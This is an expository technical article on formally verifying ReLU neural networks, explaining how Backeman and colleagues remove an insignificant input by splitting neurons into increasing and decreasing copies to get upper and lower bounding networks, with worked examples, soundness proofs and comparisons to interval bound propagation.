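# Removing low-impact inputs from neural networks for formal verification

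## The problem and the concepts it needs

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every allowed input. Networks with many inputs are hard to verify and understand, and often only some of those inputs matter much. One remedy is to rewrite the trained network without a chosen input, so that the smaller network's output is either never below or never above the original's. *Abstraction-based Reduction of Input Size for Neural Networks* (Backeman, Jelačić et al., 2023) presents a method for doing this and applies it to an industrial case.

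The case is an embedded device with 13 software functions that an operator can switch on or off. Each setting of the 13 switches is a configuration, and each configuration puts some load on the device's processor (CPU). The engineers want to know which configurations risk an overload. According to the slides of their 2023 talk, Backeman and colleagues trained a small network, with ten hidden neurons, on roughly 3,000 samples from the device. The network takes the switch positions as zeros and ones and returns a predicted load in percent. Backeman and colleagues did not assume that switching a function on always raises the load, so testing only the configuration with everything on is not enough. If a function never moves the predicted load by more than one percentage point, the engineers can leave it out of the overload check and add one point to the result.

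Thirteen switches allow 2¹³ = 8,192 configurations, and a computer can run a network of this size on all of them in moments, so enumeration would be enough for this device. Enumeration becomes impractical with 40 switches, which allow about a trillion configurations, or when an input is a continuous quantity such as temperature or speed. Backeman and colleagues give such large domains as their reason for using a verifier instead. Both methods check the network, so their results apply to the device only as far as the network predicts the device well.

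### Networks and verification questions

The method applies to feed-forward networks, in which values pass from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output, without loops. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the preceding layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the function ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. ReLU keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For an input vector x and m hidden layers, the network computes

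h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 2, …, m

NN(x) = w·hₘ + b

Here hₖ is the vector of values in hidden layer k, Wₖ is a weight matrix, and ReLU acts on each component separately. The single output neuron has weights w, bias b and no ReLU. Backeman and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and three neurons. For the input (10, 10), the first hidden neuron has the value 1.88·10 − 0.07·10 + 0.52 = 18.62, and the network's output is about 100.7.

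The input domain is the set of allowed inputs. Here it is a box, meaning that each input xᵢ can take any value from lᵢ to uᵢ, independently of the other inputs. For the 13 switches, the box is [0, 1]¹³. It contains all 8,192 configurations, as well as points where a switch is partly open, which cannot occur in the device. An upper bound that holds on the box therefore holds for every configuration, though it may be higher than necessary.

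A verification question combines a network with a condition on the input and a condition on the output. Does every x in the box [0, 10]² give the two-input network an output below 101? Verifiers usually turn such a question round and search for a counterexample, here an x in the box with NN(x) ≥ 101. That is also the convention of the yearly competition of verification tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe it. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds. The answer "sat" comes with an input that violates it, and a tool may also run out of time and return nothing. For the two-input network "unsat" is correct, since the largest output on the box is about 100.8. (The 2023 paper prints the query with 100 in place of 101, which must be a slip,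 because the point (10, 10) already exceeds 100.)

Backeman and colleagues use Marabou, an open-source verifier that Wu, Isac and colleagues describe in detail in *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Marabou translates the network and the two conditions into a set of constraints and checks whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. The weighted sums are linear constraints, which are easy to handle. The ReLUs are harder because each has two cases: the sum is negative and the output is zero, or the sum is positive and passes through unchanged. Once every ReLU has a fixed case, the network is linear and linear programming can do the check, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Marabou splits the ReLUs into cases one at a time and recomputes bounds on the neurons at each step, which often rules out many combinations at once. It came second in the 2023 competition and was not among the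 13 entrants in 2026, although *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still uses it as a state-of-the-art example of a verifier that runs on ordinary processors.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if its "proved" verdicts are never wrong, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. Marabou's core procedure for ReLU networks is both, but it can be slow because the verification problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all instances quickly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) observe that tool builders usually give up soundness, completeness, or an answer in reasonable time. Recent tools mostly give up completeness. That is the sensible choice for the overload check, since an unsound tool could approve a device that overloads, whereas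 a sound but incomplete one will at worst fail to approve a device that doesn't.

Soundness in this sense is a property of a procedure on paper, and a program that implements the procedure can still make errors. Ladner and colleagues list 8 of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The counts range from 955 for an early prototype to one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 instances. Floating-point arithmetic creates a further problem, because rounding makes a sum in a deployed network depend on the order of its terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that proofs about the exact, full-precision network therefore concern the wrong network.

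A "sat" answer is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. An "unsat" answer is harder to check, because the proof may have to record every case split, and the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). Marabou can write out such a proof for a separate program to check. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) also reports an external checker in the language Imandra. This matters for input removal because the useful answers are nearly always "unsat", meaning that no input pushes the output, or the effect of a function, above the limit.

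### Intervals and linear bounds

Abstract interpretation avoids case splitting. It passes simple descriptions of whole sets of values through the network instead of single inputs, and makes each description large enough to include every value that can actually occur. The simplest description is an interval. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the rules for computing with intervals, and a ReLU network needs only two of them. For a weighted sum z = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ + b with each xᵢ in [lᵢ, uᵢ], the lower bound is b plus the sum of the smaller of cᵢlᵢ and cᵢuᵢ, and the upper bound is b plus the sum of the larger. A negative weight swaps the two ends of its input's interval. For a ReLU, the interval [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], because ReLU never decreases. Applying these rules layer by layer is called interval bound propagation.

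The slides by Backeman and colleagues contain a network small enough to do by hand, with one input and two hidden neurons:

NN(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x)

Let x range over [−1, 1]. Then 2x − 1 lies in [−3, 1], so the neuron ReLU(2x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. Since −x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(−x) also lies in [0, 1]. The output therefore lies in [0 + 3·0, 1 + 3·1] = [0, 4]. The upper bound is sound because no x gives an output above 4, but no x reaches 4 either, since ReLU(2x − 1) reaches 1 only at x = 1 and ReLU(−x) reaches 1 only at x = −1. The true maximum is 3, at x = −1. The interval rules keep the range of each neuron but discard the fact that both neurons depend on the same x, so they add two maxima that never occur together. As a result, the analysis cannot prove that the output stays below 3.5, although it does. This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic, and according to *Optimized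 Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) it affects deep networks in particular.

One way to tighten the bounds is to split the domain. On [−1, 0] the neuron ReLU(2x − 1) is always zero, and the rules give [0, 3]. On [0, 1] the neuron ReLU(−x) is always zero, and they give [0, 1]. The larger of the two upper bounds, 3, is the exact maximum. But halving the range of each of n inputs produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is one reason to want fewer inputs.

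The other remedy is to keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Linear bounds do this by enclosing each neuron, and finally the output, between a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs. If the sum z entering a ReLU ranges over [l, u] with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. In the example this gives ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the first to three times the second gives NN(x) ≤ 2 − x. On [−1, 1] the largest value of 2 − x is 3, which is the network's true maximum. The bound is not exact everywhere, since at x = 0 it is 2 and the network returns 0.

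Urban (2024), in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, gives the example of a network that classifies by the larger of two outputs. Intervals put one output in [0, 10] and the other in [−4, 4]. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove which output is larger. An analysis that expresses the neurons as linear functions of the inputs gives [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which proves that the first is larger. Such analyses take more time and memory than intervals, but they scale to much larger networks than exhaustive case splitting does. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, ran DeepPoly, a widely used analysis with linear bounds, on an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. The strongest tools in the 2026 competition combine linear bounds with splitting, and Marabou also computes linear bounds by default during its search.

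### Three meanings of "this input does not matter"

An engineer who says that a function does not matter may mean any of three claims, and they call for different proofs.

The strictest claim is that the input is unused, meaning that changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other inputs have. Trained networks rarely meet this condition, because training seldom sets all the weights leaving an input to exactly zero. An input can still be unused within a given box, for instance if every neuron it feeds outputs zero throughout that box.

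Backeman and colleagues work with a weaker claim that allows a tolerance. Write x[i→c] for the vector x with its i-th entry replaced by c. The input xᵢ is insignificant with respect to a threshold T if, for every x in the box,

max NN(x[i→c]) − min NN(x[i→c]) ≤ T,

where c runs over all allowed values of xᵢ. The largest value that the left side takes anywhere in the box is the impact of the input. With T = 0 the definition describes an unused input. With T = 1 in the CPU case it describes a function that never shifts the predicted load by more than one percentage point, and the bounds that Backeman and colleagues computed for the 13 functions run from about 1.2 to 9.8 points.

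The words "for every x" matter because one input's impact can depend on the value of another. In the two-input network above, when the first input is 10, moving the second from 0 to 10 changes the output by less than 0.1. When the first input is 0, the output ranges from about 0.64 to 1.34 over the same interval, a spread of 0.7. Testing only the first setting would therefore underestimate the impact roughly ninefold. Sampling more settings makes such an error less likely, but ruling it out requires a proof over the whole box.

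The third claim concerns a single prediction. Suppose the device raises an alarm when the predicted load exceeds 90%, and some configuration has a predicted load of 60%. A function that accounts for 10 of those points is irrelevant to the verdict "no alarm", because the load stays below 90% with or without it, yet its impact is at least 10. Conversely, a function with an impact of one point can raise another configuration's predicted load from 89.5% to 90.5% and trigger the alarm. Neither claim implies the other. Formal work on explanations uses the single-prediction sense. An abductive explanation, as Wu and colleagues define it, is a subset of the inputs that provably determines the network's output, whatever allowed values the remaining inputs take. An engineer can use this to understand why one configuration raised an alarm, but not to justify dropping an input from a check of all configurations,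 for which the claim with a threshold is the right one.

### Abstracting a network and interpreting it abstractly

Abstract interpretation and network abstraction are easily confused because their names are similar. Abstract interpretation analyzes the original network by computing with sets of values, while network abstraction replaces it with a simpler network whose output bounds the original's. *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) makes a related distinction between tools such as DeepPoly, which run a given network on abstract values, and its own approach of putting abstract values in the weight matrices.

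The 2023 method abstracts the network. It extends earlier work by Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, who reduced the number of hidden neurons, to the input layer. Removing input i yields an upper network NN⁺ and a lower network NN⁻. Both take the vector x′, which is x without its i-th entry, and satisfy NN⁻(x′) ≤ NN(x) ≤ NN⁺(x′) for every x in the box. If NN⁺ stays under 90% for every setting of the remaining 12 switches, so does the original for every setting of all 13. If NN⁺ exceeds 90% somewhere, the violation may be a false alarm, because the original may still stay under 90%.

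Interval bound propagation and input removal give different results even for a single neuron, such as NN(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs in [0, 1]. Interval bound propagation returns one interval for the whole box, [0, 1]. Removing x₂ by fixing it at its lowest value, 0, gives the upper network NN⁺(x₁) = ReLU(x₁), which still depends on x₁ and bounds the output above by 0.2 when x₁ is 0.2. Because NN⁺ is an ordinary ReLU network, Marabou can apply its own linear bounds and case splits to it.

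## How an input is removed while the output stays bounded

In ReLU(x₁ − x₂), increasing the input x₂ can only lower the output, so holding x₂ at its lowest value gives an upper bound. In a network with several layers, the same input usually raises the output along some paths and lowers it along others, so neither end of its range is right for every path. Backeman and colleagues therefore split the input into two copies, one for the paths that raise the output and one for the paths that lower it, and hold the copies at opposite ends of the range.

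Their paper works this out on the two-input network introduced above. With a letter for each hidden neuron, the network is

A = ReLU(1.88x₁ − 0.07x₂ + 0.52)

B = ReLU(1.38x₁ + 0.15x₂ − 0.31)

C = ReLU(2.06A + 0.81B − 0.23)

D = ReLU(1.32A + 0.93B − 0.66)

E = ReLU(0.50A − 0.91B − 0.08)

NN(x₁, x₂) = 1.56C + 0.59D − 0.23E − 0.07

Both inputs range over [0, 10], and x₂ is the input to remove.

### Labelling the neurons

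The labels "increasing" and "decreasing" come from Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*. To classify a neuron, they cut the network at its layer and treat that layer as the input. With the rest of the layer unchanged, a neuron is increasing if raising its value raises the output, and decreasing if lowering its value raises the output. Their formal definition requires a strict rise, which a ReLU network may not meet because a later neuron can stay at zero and block the change. The bounds only require that the output not fall.

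Testing this definition directly would require solving a verification problem for every neuron. Elboher and colleagues instead determine the labels from the signs of the weights, working backwards from the output. The output neuron is increasing by definition. A neuron in the last hidden layer is increasing if its weight to the output is positive and decreasing if it is negative. For earlier layers, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, write the rule as a product. They assign +1 to increasing neurons and −1 to decreasing ones, then multiply each outgoing weight by the value assigned to the neuron it leads to. A positive product means that raising the source neuron can only raise the output through that connection. A neuron is increasing if all its products are positive and decreasing if all are negative. A weight of zero has no effect and can count either way.

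In the example, C and D are increasing and E is decreasing. B has positive weights to C and D and a negative weight to E, so raising B raises C and D and lowers E. All three changes raise the output, so B is increasing. A has positive weights to all three, so raising A raises the output through C and D but lowers it through E. A therefore gets no label.

The rule is more cautious than necessary. E is above zero only when 0.50A exceeds 0.08, or A > 0.16, and C is then above zero as well. Raising A by one unit in that region adds at least 1.56 · 2.06 ≈ 3.21 to the output through C and subtracts only 0.23 · 0.50 ≈ 0.12 through E, so increasing A never lowers the output. The rule does not detect this because it compares the signs of the weights and ignores their sizes. The result is an extra neuron and possibly a looser bound, but the bound remains valid.

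### Splitting a neuron with a mixed effect

A neuron without a label becomes two neurons. Both copies keep its bias and all its incoming weights. One copy takes the outgoing connections with positive products, and the other takes those with negative products. In the example, A⁺ feeds C and D, and A⁻ feeds E:

A⁺ = A⁻ = ReLU(1.88x₁ − 0.07x₂ + 0.52)

C = ReLU(2.06A⁺ + 0.81B − 0.23)

D = ReLU(1.32A⁺ + 0.93B − 0.66)

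E = ReLU(0.50A⁻ − 0.91B − 0.08)

The new network computes the same function. The two copies have the same inputs, so they have the same value for every x. Each neuron in the next layer receives that value, multiplied by the old weight, from exactly one copy, so its sum is unchanged. Backeman and colleagues observe that this is true however the outgoing connections are divided. Dividing them by sign also makes A⁺ increasing and A⁻ decreasing.

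Splitting a neuron creates extra connections from the layer before, since both copies keep the incoming weights. The copies do not multiply from layer to layer, because a neuron needs only one copy for the connections that raise the output and one for those that lower it, however many neurons the next layer has. Liu and colleagues state in a lemma that labelling every hidden neuron at most doubles the size of the network. The number of connections between hidden layers also at most doubles, because each copy receives one connection for every original neuron in the layer before. Neurons in the last hidden layer have a single outgoing weight and never need splitting, so a network with one hidden layer does not grow.

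Elboher and colleagues report that preparing a network multiplies its number of hidden neurons by four. Besides labeling neurons as increasing or decreasing, they sort them by the sign of their outgoing weights, which is needed to merge hidden neurons but not to remove inputs. Their test networks, from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each grow from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200. The increasing and decreasing labels alone would produce at most 600.

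### Replacing the input with two constants

Elboher and colleagues leave the input layer as it is. Backeman and colleagues treat the unwanted input like one more neuron with a mixed effect. They split x₂ into an increasing copy x₂⁺ and a decreasing copy x₂⁻ by the same sign rule. For the upper network they set x₂⁺ to its maximum, 10, and x₂⁻ to its minimum, 0. A constant times a weight is a constant, so it can go into the bias of the neuron that receives it:

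new bias = old bias + weight · (value of the copy)

After this step, the network no longer contains x₂. The lower network comes from the same split with the extremes swapped, so x₂⁺ is 0 and x₂⁻ is 10.

| First-layer neuron | Label | Weight from x₂ | Fed by | Old bias | Bias in upper network | Bias in lower network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A⁺ | increasing | −0.07 | x₂⁻ | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.18 |
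| A⁻ | decreasing | −0.07 | x₂⁺ | 0.52 | −0.18 | 0.52 |
| B | increasing | 0.15 | x₂⁺ | −0.31 | 1.19 | −0.31 |

All other weights and biases stay the same. At (10, 10), the original network has A = 18.62, B = 14.99, C ≈ 50.27, D ≈ 37.86 and E = 0, and outputs about 100.69. For x₁ = 10, the upper network has A⁺ = 19.32, A⁻ = 18.62, B = 14.99, C ≈ 51.71, D ≈ 38.78 and E = 0, and outputs about 103.48, while the lower network outputs about 97.97.

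Only a small part of the difference between 100.69 and 103.48 is unavoidable, because the upper network has to cover every value of x₂ and not just 10. With x₁ = 10, the original network's largest output is about 100.76, at x₂ = 0, so the upper network is about 2.72 higher than it needs to be. When x₂ rises from 0 to 10, A falls by 0.7, which lowers the output by about 2.79, and B rises by 1.5, which raises the output by about 2.72. These effects nearly cancel in the original network, but the upper network uses x₂ = 10 for B and x₂ = 0 for A⁺, a combination that no real input produces, so it includes the increase from B without the decrease from A. The lower network does the opposite, so the gap between the two networks overstates the effect of x₂.

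Without such conflicts, the bound is exact. If every connection from an input leads to the increasing copy, the decreasing copy has no connections from that input, so one constant is enough. The upper network is then the original network with that input fixed at its maximum, so its output is the largest value the original can reach for the given values of the other inputs. In the CPU example, this would happen for a function whose switch raises the predicted load along every path.

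### Why the bound holds

Elboher and colleagues omit, for lack of space, the proof that their merging step is sound, and Backeman and colleagues say only that the soundness of theirs follows from the construction. The proof is short enough to give in full. Let xᵢ be the input to remove, with range [lᵢ, uᵢ], and let x′ be the vector of the other inputs. Write F(p, q, x′) for the output of the split network when the increasing copy of xᵢ has value p and the decreasing copy has value q. Splitting does not change the function, so F(xᵢ, xᵢ, x′) = NN(x).

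It remains to show that F never falls when p rises or q falls. Suppose p rises. Its weights into the first hidden layer are positive or zero for increasing neurons and negative or zero for decreasing ones, so no increasing neuron in that layer falls and no decreasing neuron rises. Now suppose the same is true of some hidden layer. An increasing neuron in the next layer receives positive weights only from increasing neurons and negative weights only from decreasing ones, so its weighted sum cannot fall. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the neuron's value cannot fall either. For a decreasing neuron the signs are reversed, so its value cannot rise. The same therefore holds for every later layer, including the output, which counts as an increasing neuron and so cannot fall. If q falls instead, the first hidden layer changes in the same directions, and the rest of the argument is the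 same.

For every xᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ this gives

NN(x) = F(xᵢ, xᵢ, x′) ≤ F(uᵢ, xᵢ, x′) ≤ F(uᵢ, lᵢ, x′) = NN⁺(x′).

Moving p down to lᵢ and q up to uᵢ gives NN⁻(x′) = F(lᵢ, uᵢ, x′) ≤ NN(x) in the same way.

The proof uses only the range of the removed input, so the inequality holds for any values of the other inputs, including values outside their ranges. Narrowing the range of xᵢ can only tighten the bounds, and if the range is a single point, both networks equal the original.

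The proof also covers removing several inputs. After the first removal, every hidden neuron has a label, so removing another input only changes the biases of the first layer and adds no neurons. The order of removal makes no difference, because each input adds its own constants to those biases. In floating-point arithmetic, these additions may round in the wrong direction, so a program that builds the upper network can round the new biases of increasing neurons up and those of decreasing neurons down, since either change can only raise the output.

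Liu and colleagues do the same to hidden neurons. Their operation Freeze replaces an increasing hidden neuron with its upper bound, or a decreasing one with its lower bound, and a second operation, Propagate, moves the constant into the biases of the next layer. In their small example, an increasing neuron with the range [0, 2] becomes the constant 2, and the output for one input goes from 5 to 7. An input is easier to freeze than a hidden neuron because the box already gives its range. For hidden neurons, Liu and colleagues must first compute bounds with a separate analysis, and must show that bounds computed once on the original network remain usable after other neurons change.

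### Removing every input gives the interval bounds

Removing every input in this way yields exactly the bounds given by interval bound propagation, which can be shown by writing both computations in the same form. Backeman and colleagues do not make this comparison.

Split each weight matrix Wₖ into Pₖ, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and Qₖ, which keeps the negative entries, so that Wₖ = Pₖ + Qₖ. Let lₖ and uₖ be the vectors of lower and upper bounds for layer k, with l₀ and u₀ holding the lowest and highest values of the inputs. Interval bound propagation computes

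uₖ = ReLU(Pₖuₖ₋₁ + Qₖlₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

lₖ = ReLU(Pₖlₖ₋₁ + Qₖuₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues write the rules this way in *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* (2022). Other papers, including *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) and *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023), start from the midpoint of each interval and add or subtract half its width times the absolute weights. The two forms are algebraically equal.

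Now split every neuron of the original network, including those that do not need it, since a copy without outgoing connections does no harm. Let pₖ be the vector of values of the increasing copies in layer k, and qₖ that of the decreasing copies. By the sign rule, an increasing copy receives its positive weights from increasing copies and its negative weights from decreasing ones. For a decreasing copy it is the other way round. Hence

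pₖ = ReLU(Pₖpₖ₋₁ + Qₖqₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

qₖ = ReLU(Pₖqₖ₋₁ + Qₖpₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

These are the interval rules with p in place of u and q in place of l. When every input is removed for the upper network, p₀ = u₀ and q₀ = l₀. The increasing copies then carry the upper bounds through the network, the decreasing copies carry the lower bounds, and the output is the upper interval bound. Starting with p₀ = l₀ and q₀ = u₀ instead gives the lower interval bound.

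If xᵢ is the only input removed, p₀ and q₀ differ in just that entry. So NN⁺(x′) is the upper end of the interval that interval bound propagation returns when xᵢ covers its whole range and every other input is fixed at its value in x′. Evaluating NN⁺ at a single point therefore takes one run of interval bound propagation and does not require rewriting the network. The rewritten network is useful when a verifier must search over all values of the remaining inputs.

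The ranges of the worked network on the box [0, 10]² illustrate the relation:

| | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.64 | 100.76 |
| Lower and upper network without x₂ | −0.14 | 103.48 |
| Both inputs removed, or interval bound propagation | −2.27 | 103.48 |

Keeping an input exact improves a bound only where the interval rules would have used conflicting values of that input. This happens at the lower end, where removing only x₂ gives a much better bound than the interval rules. To make E, which lowers the output, as large as possible, the interval rules use x₁ = 10 for A and x₁ = 0 for B. They also use x₁ = 0 for C and D, whereas the lower network has to use the same x₁ throughout. At the upper end there is no gain, because the upper network reaches its maximum at x₁ = 10, where E is zero, and the interval rules also use x₁ = 10 and E = 0. Neither method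 can therefore prove that the output stays below 101, which Marabou proves on the original network.

Davydov and colleagues prove a matching result from the theory of mixed-monotone systems, which control engineers use to enclose the possible states of a system. They show that for feed-forward networks, their doubled network returns the same bounds as interval bound propagation. They also show that, given intervals for the previous layer, each neuron's interval is the smallest that is sound. The looseness therefore comes from passing intervals through several layers in succession, which is where the dependency problem arises.

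### The same function can have looser or tighter bounds

In the theory of mixed-monotone systems, the split network F is a decomposition function. As Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, define it, a decomposition function of f is a function d(p, q) that equals f(x) when p = q = x, never falls as p rises and never rises as q rises. A function has many decompositions, and some give wider intervals than others. Their example is f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two small ReLU networks compute this function on that range:

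f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Removing x from the first network gives an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2 and a lower bound of 0 − 2 = −2. Removing it from the second gives 1 and −1. Fingerhut and colleagues report these two enclosures for their decompositions. The upper bound from the second network is exact, while the one from the first is twice the true maximum, even though the two networks give the same output for every input. A loose bound on an input may therefore reflect how training happened to arrange the weights, and retraining the network may change it.

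Better weights cannot always remove the looseness. Fingerhut and colleagues consider networks that are the difference of two non-decreasing functions. They prove that the interval is at least as wide as the function's total variation, which is the largest possible sum of its rises and falls as the inputs increase. In the example, the function rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the interval is at least 2 wide, twice the width of the true range. They build networks with this structure and penalize wide intervals during training, which brings the width to within 0.5% of this minimum. The method of Backeman and colleagues is applied to a finished network and cannot change its weights. As future work, they suggest that adding a training goal, such as small weights on the connections from the inputs, might make the method more useful.

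For a finished network, *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (2021) offers another remedy. It applies a decomposition to every block of consecutive layers, rather than bounding one layer after another, and keeps the tightest intervals that result. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers. The method improves on a single decomposition of the whole network, but it produces an interval for a given box. A verifier cannot search that interval for the worst values of the remaining inputs, as it can with NN⁺.

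### Costs and possible extensions

The main drawback is that the hidden layers grow. Removing one input from a deep network can duplicate nearly all of its hidden neurons, and the two copies of a neuron cannot simply be merged afterwards because they compute different values. In the first hidden layer their biases differ, and in later layers they receive different values from the previous layer. The verifier then has one fewer input but may have many more ReLUs to split into cases. Removing several inputs together improves this trade-off, because the neurons are duplicated only once.

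The construction also assumes a single output, since "increasing" and "decreasing" refer to that output. In a network with several outputs, a neuron may raise one and lower another. One can label the network separately for each output, or turn the condition of interest into a single number. Elboher and colleagues use the second option to check whether y₂ exceeds y₁ or y₃. They add two neurons, ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and sum their values, which gives a positive number exactly when the condition holds. They say the number of extra neurons is typically negligible compared with the size of the network.

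Backeman and colleagues restrict the method to ReLU, but their soundness proof uses only one property of ReLU, that a larger input never gives a smaller output. If the verifier supports them, the same construction therefore works for the sigmoid function, the hyperbolic tangent and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. Merging neurons, however, can fail with leaky ReLU. *Abstract Neural Networks* gives an example in which two hidden neurons have the values 1 and −0.5 and pass them to two different outputs. Replacing the pair with a single neuron whose weights are intervals forces both outputs to have the same sign, so the merged network no longer covers the original. Input removal avoids this problem because it keeps the hidden neurons separate.

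Other kinds of layer can be treated in the same way if the direction of each effect is known. Max pooling outputs the largest of several values, so its output never falls when one of them rises. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at many positions of an image. Its positive and negative parts P and Q do too, so the doubled layer is also convolutional, with twice as many channels. The method also handles connections that skip layers, because the labels can be assigned backwards through any network without loops. Products of two computed values, as in the attention layers of language models, are an obstacle because whether raising one factor raises the product depends on the sign of the other, which may change from input to input.

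Activation functions that both rise and fall need an extra step. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) writes such a function as σ = σ₊ − σ₋, where σ₊ adds up the rises of σ, σ₋ adds up its falls, and neither part ever falls. Each neuron with activation σ is then split into two, one for each part, and the sign rule applies to both. The network still computes the same function, but the bounds may be looser. For the absolute value on [−1, 1], the parts are max(z, 0) and min(z, 0). Bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 1 − (−1) = 2, although |z| never exceeds 1. *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025), a paper on controller design, uses interval bound propagation only with activation functions that never fall. Its stated reason is that this takes little computation,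 while methods for other functions might take a lot.

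## How the impact of an input is bounded

An upper and a lower network for the same input enclose the original output, so the gap between them limits how far that input can move the output. An input's impact is the largest change it can cause while the other inputs stay fixed. Backeman and colleagues use the gap to prove that an input is insignificant, meaning that its impact is at most a threshold T. In the paper, T is an integer, but the method does not require this, and they also try a threshold of 0.5 in their talk.

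### The difference network

The difference network for xᵢ computes

NNdiff(x′) = NN⁺(x′) − NN⁻(x′),

where x′ is again x without its i-th entry. To build it, Backeman and colleagues place the two bounding networks side by side, connect each remaining input to both, and add a final neuron that takes the upper output with weight 1 and the lower output with weight −1. The result is an ordinary ReLU network with one output, so Marabou can check whether that output ever exceeds T.

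The maximum of this network is at least the impact of xᵢ. To see why, fix the other inputs at x′. For every value c of the removed input, NN⁻(x′) ≤ NN(x[i→c]) ≤ NN⁺(x′). This holds for the c that gives the largest output and for the c that gives the smallest, so

max NN(x[i→c]) − min NN(x[i→c]) ≤ NN⁺(x′) − NN⁻(x′) = NNdiff(x′).

Taking the maximum over the whole box on both sides gives the claim. If the verifier proves that NNdiff never exceeds T, then xᵢ is insignificant.

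A failed proof doesn't show that an input is significant. A counterexample is a point x′ where the two bounding networks lie more than T apart, and the original network's output may change much less there. In one example, Backeman and colleagues train a network to compute 100x₁ + x₂ and take Marabou's answer as an indication that x₁ is significant. With a coefficient of 100 it surely is, but the answer from the difference network doesn't prove it. Running the original network at x′ with several values of xᵢ proves that xᵢ is significant if two of the outputs differ by more than T. If they don't, xᵢ could still be significant, because it may have a larger effect elsewhere in the box.

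The two bounding networks have the same weights and differ only in the biases of the first hidden layer. This makes it possible to build the difference network with fewer neurons than Backeman and colleagues use. Double every hidden neuron, and let pⱼ and qⱼ be the values of the increasing and decreasing copies of neuron j in the last hidden layer of the upper network. The lower network starts from the same two constants in swapped order, so its increasing copies have the values qⱼ and its decreasing copies the values pⱼ. One doubled network therefore supplies both bounds, and

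NNdiff(x′) = |w₁|(p₁ − q₁) + |w₂|(p₂ − q₂) + …,

where wⱼ is the weight from neuron j to the output. If the original has N hidden neurons, this takes 2N, whereas two separate bounding networks can take nearly 4N. The formula also explains why the bound can be loose. Each pⱼ − qⱼ is the width of an interval and is never negative, and each weight enters by its absolute value, so no term can cancel another.

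### A bound eight times too large

In the worked network with hidden neurons A to E, the two bounding networks without x₂ give 103.48 and 97.97 at x₁ = 10. The difference network therefore returns 5.51, about 72 times the 0.076 by which x₂ actually changes the output there.

The cause is the conflict between A and B that already loosened the upper network. At x₁ = 10, one unit of x₂ changes the output by

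−0.07 · (1.56·2.06 + 0.59·1.32) ≈ −0.279 through A,

+0.15 · (1.56·0.81 + 0.59·0.93) ≈ +0.272 through B.

In the original network, these effects almost cancel. The difference network instead adds their sizes, giving 5.51 over the full range of ten units.

The cancellation occurs only when both neurons are positive. At x₁ = 0, A falls to zero when x₂ reaches about 7.4, and only B changes as x₂ increases from there to 10, which is why the output varies by 0.70. It varies no more than this at any other value of x₁, so the impact of x₂ is 0.70.

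The difference network reaches its own maximum, about 5.60, at x₁ ≈ 0.315, where E is positive in the lower half and adds a little to the gap. So x₂ is insignificant for a threshold of 1, but the method cannot prove this for any threshold below 5.60, eight times the impact. A better verifier would not help, since 5.60 is the exact maximum of the difference network. (Backeman and colleagues look for the smallest provable threshold by repeated queries.)

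Dividing the range of the removed input tightens the bound. If the range of x₂ is split into [0, 5] and [5, 10], each half has its own upper and lower network, with constants that are closer together. The impact is then at most the largest gap between any upper network and any lower network at the same x′. At x₁ = 10, splitting the range in half lowers the bound from 5.51 to 2.79, and splitting it into ten equal parts lowers it to 0.62. More parts require more comparisons, with four for two parts and a hundred for ten.

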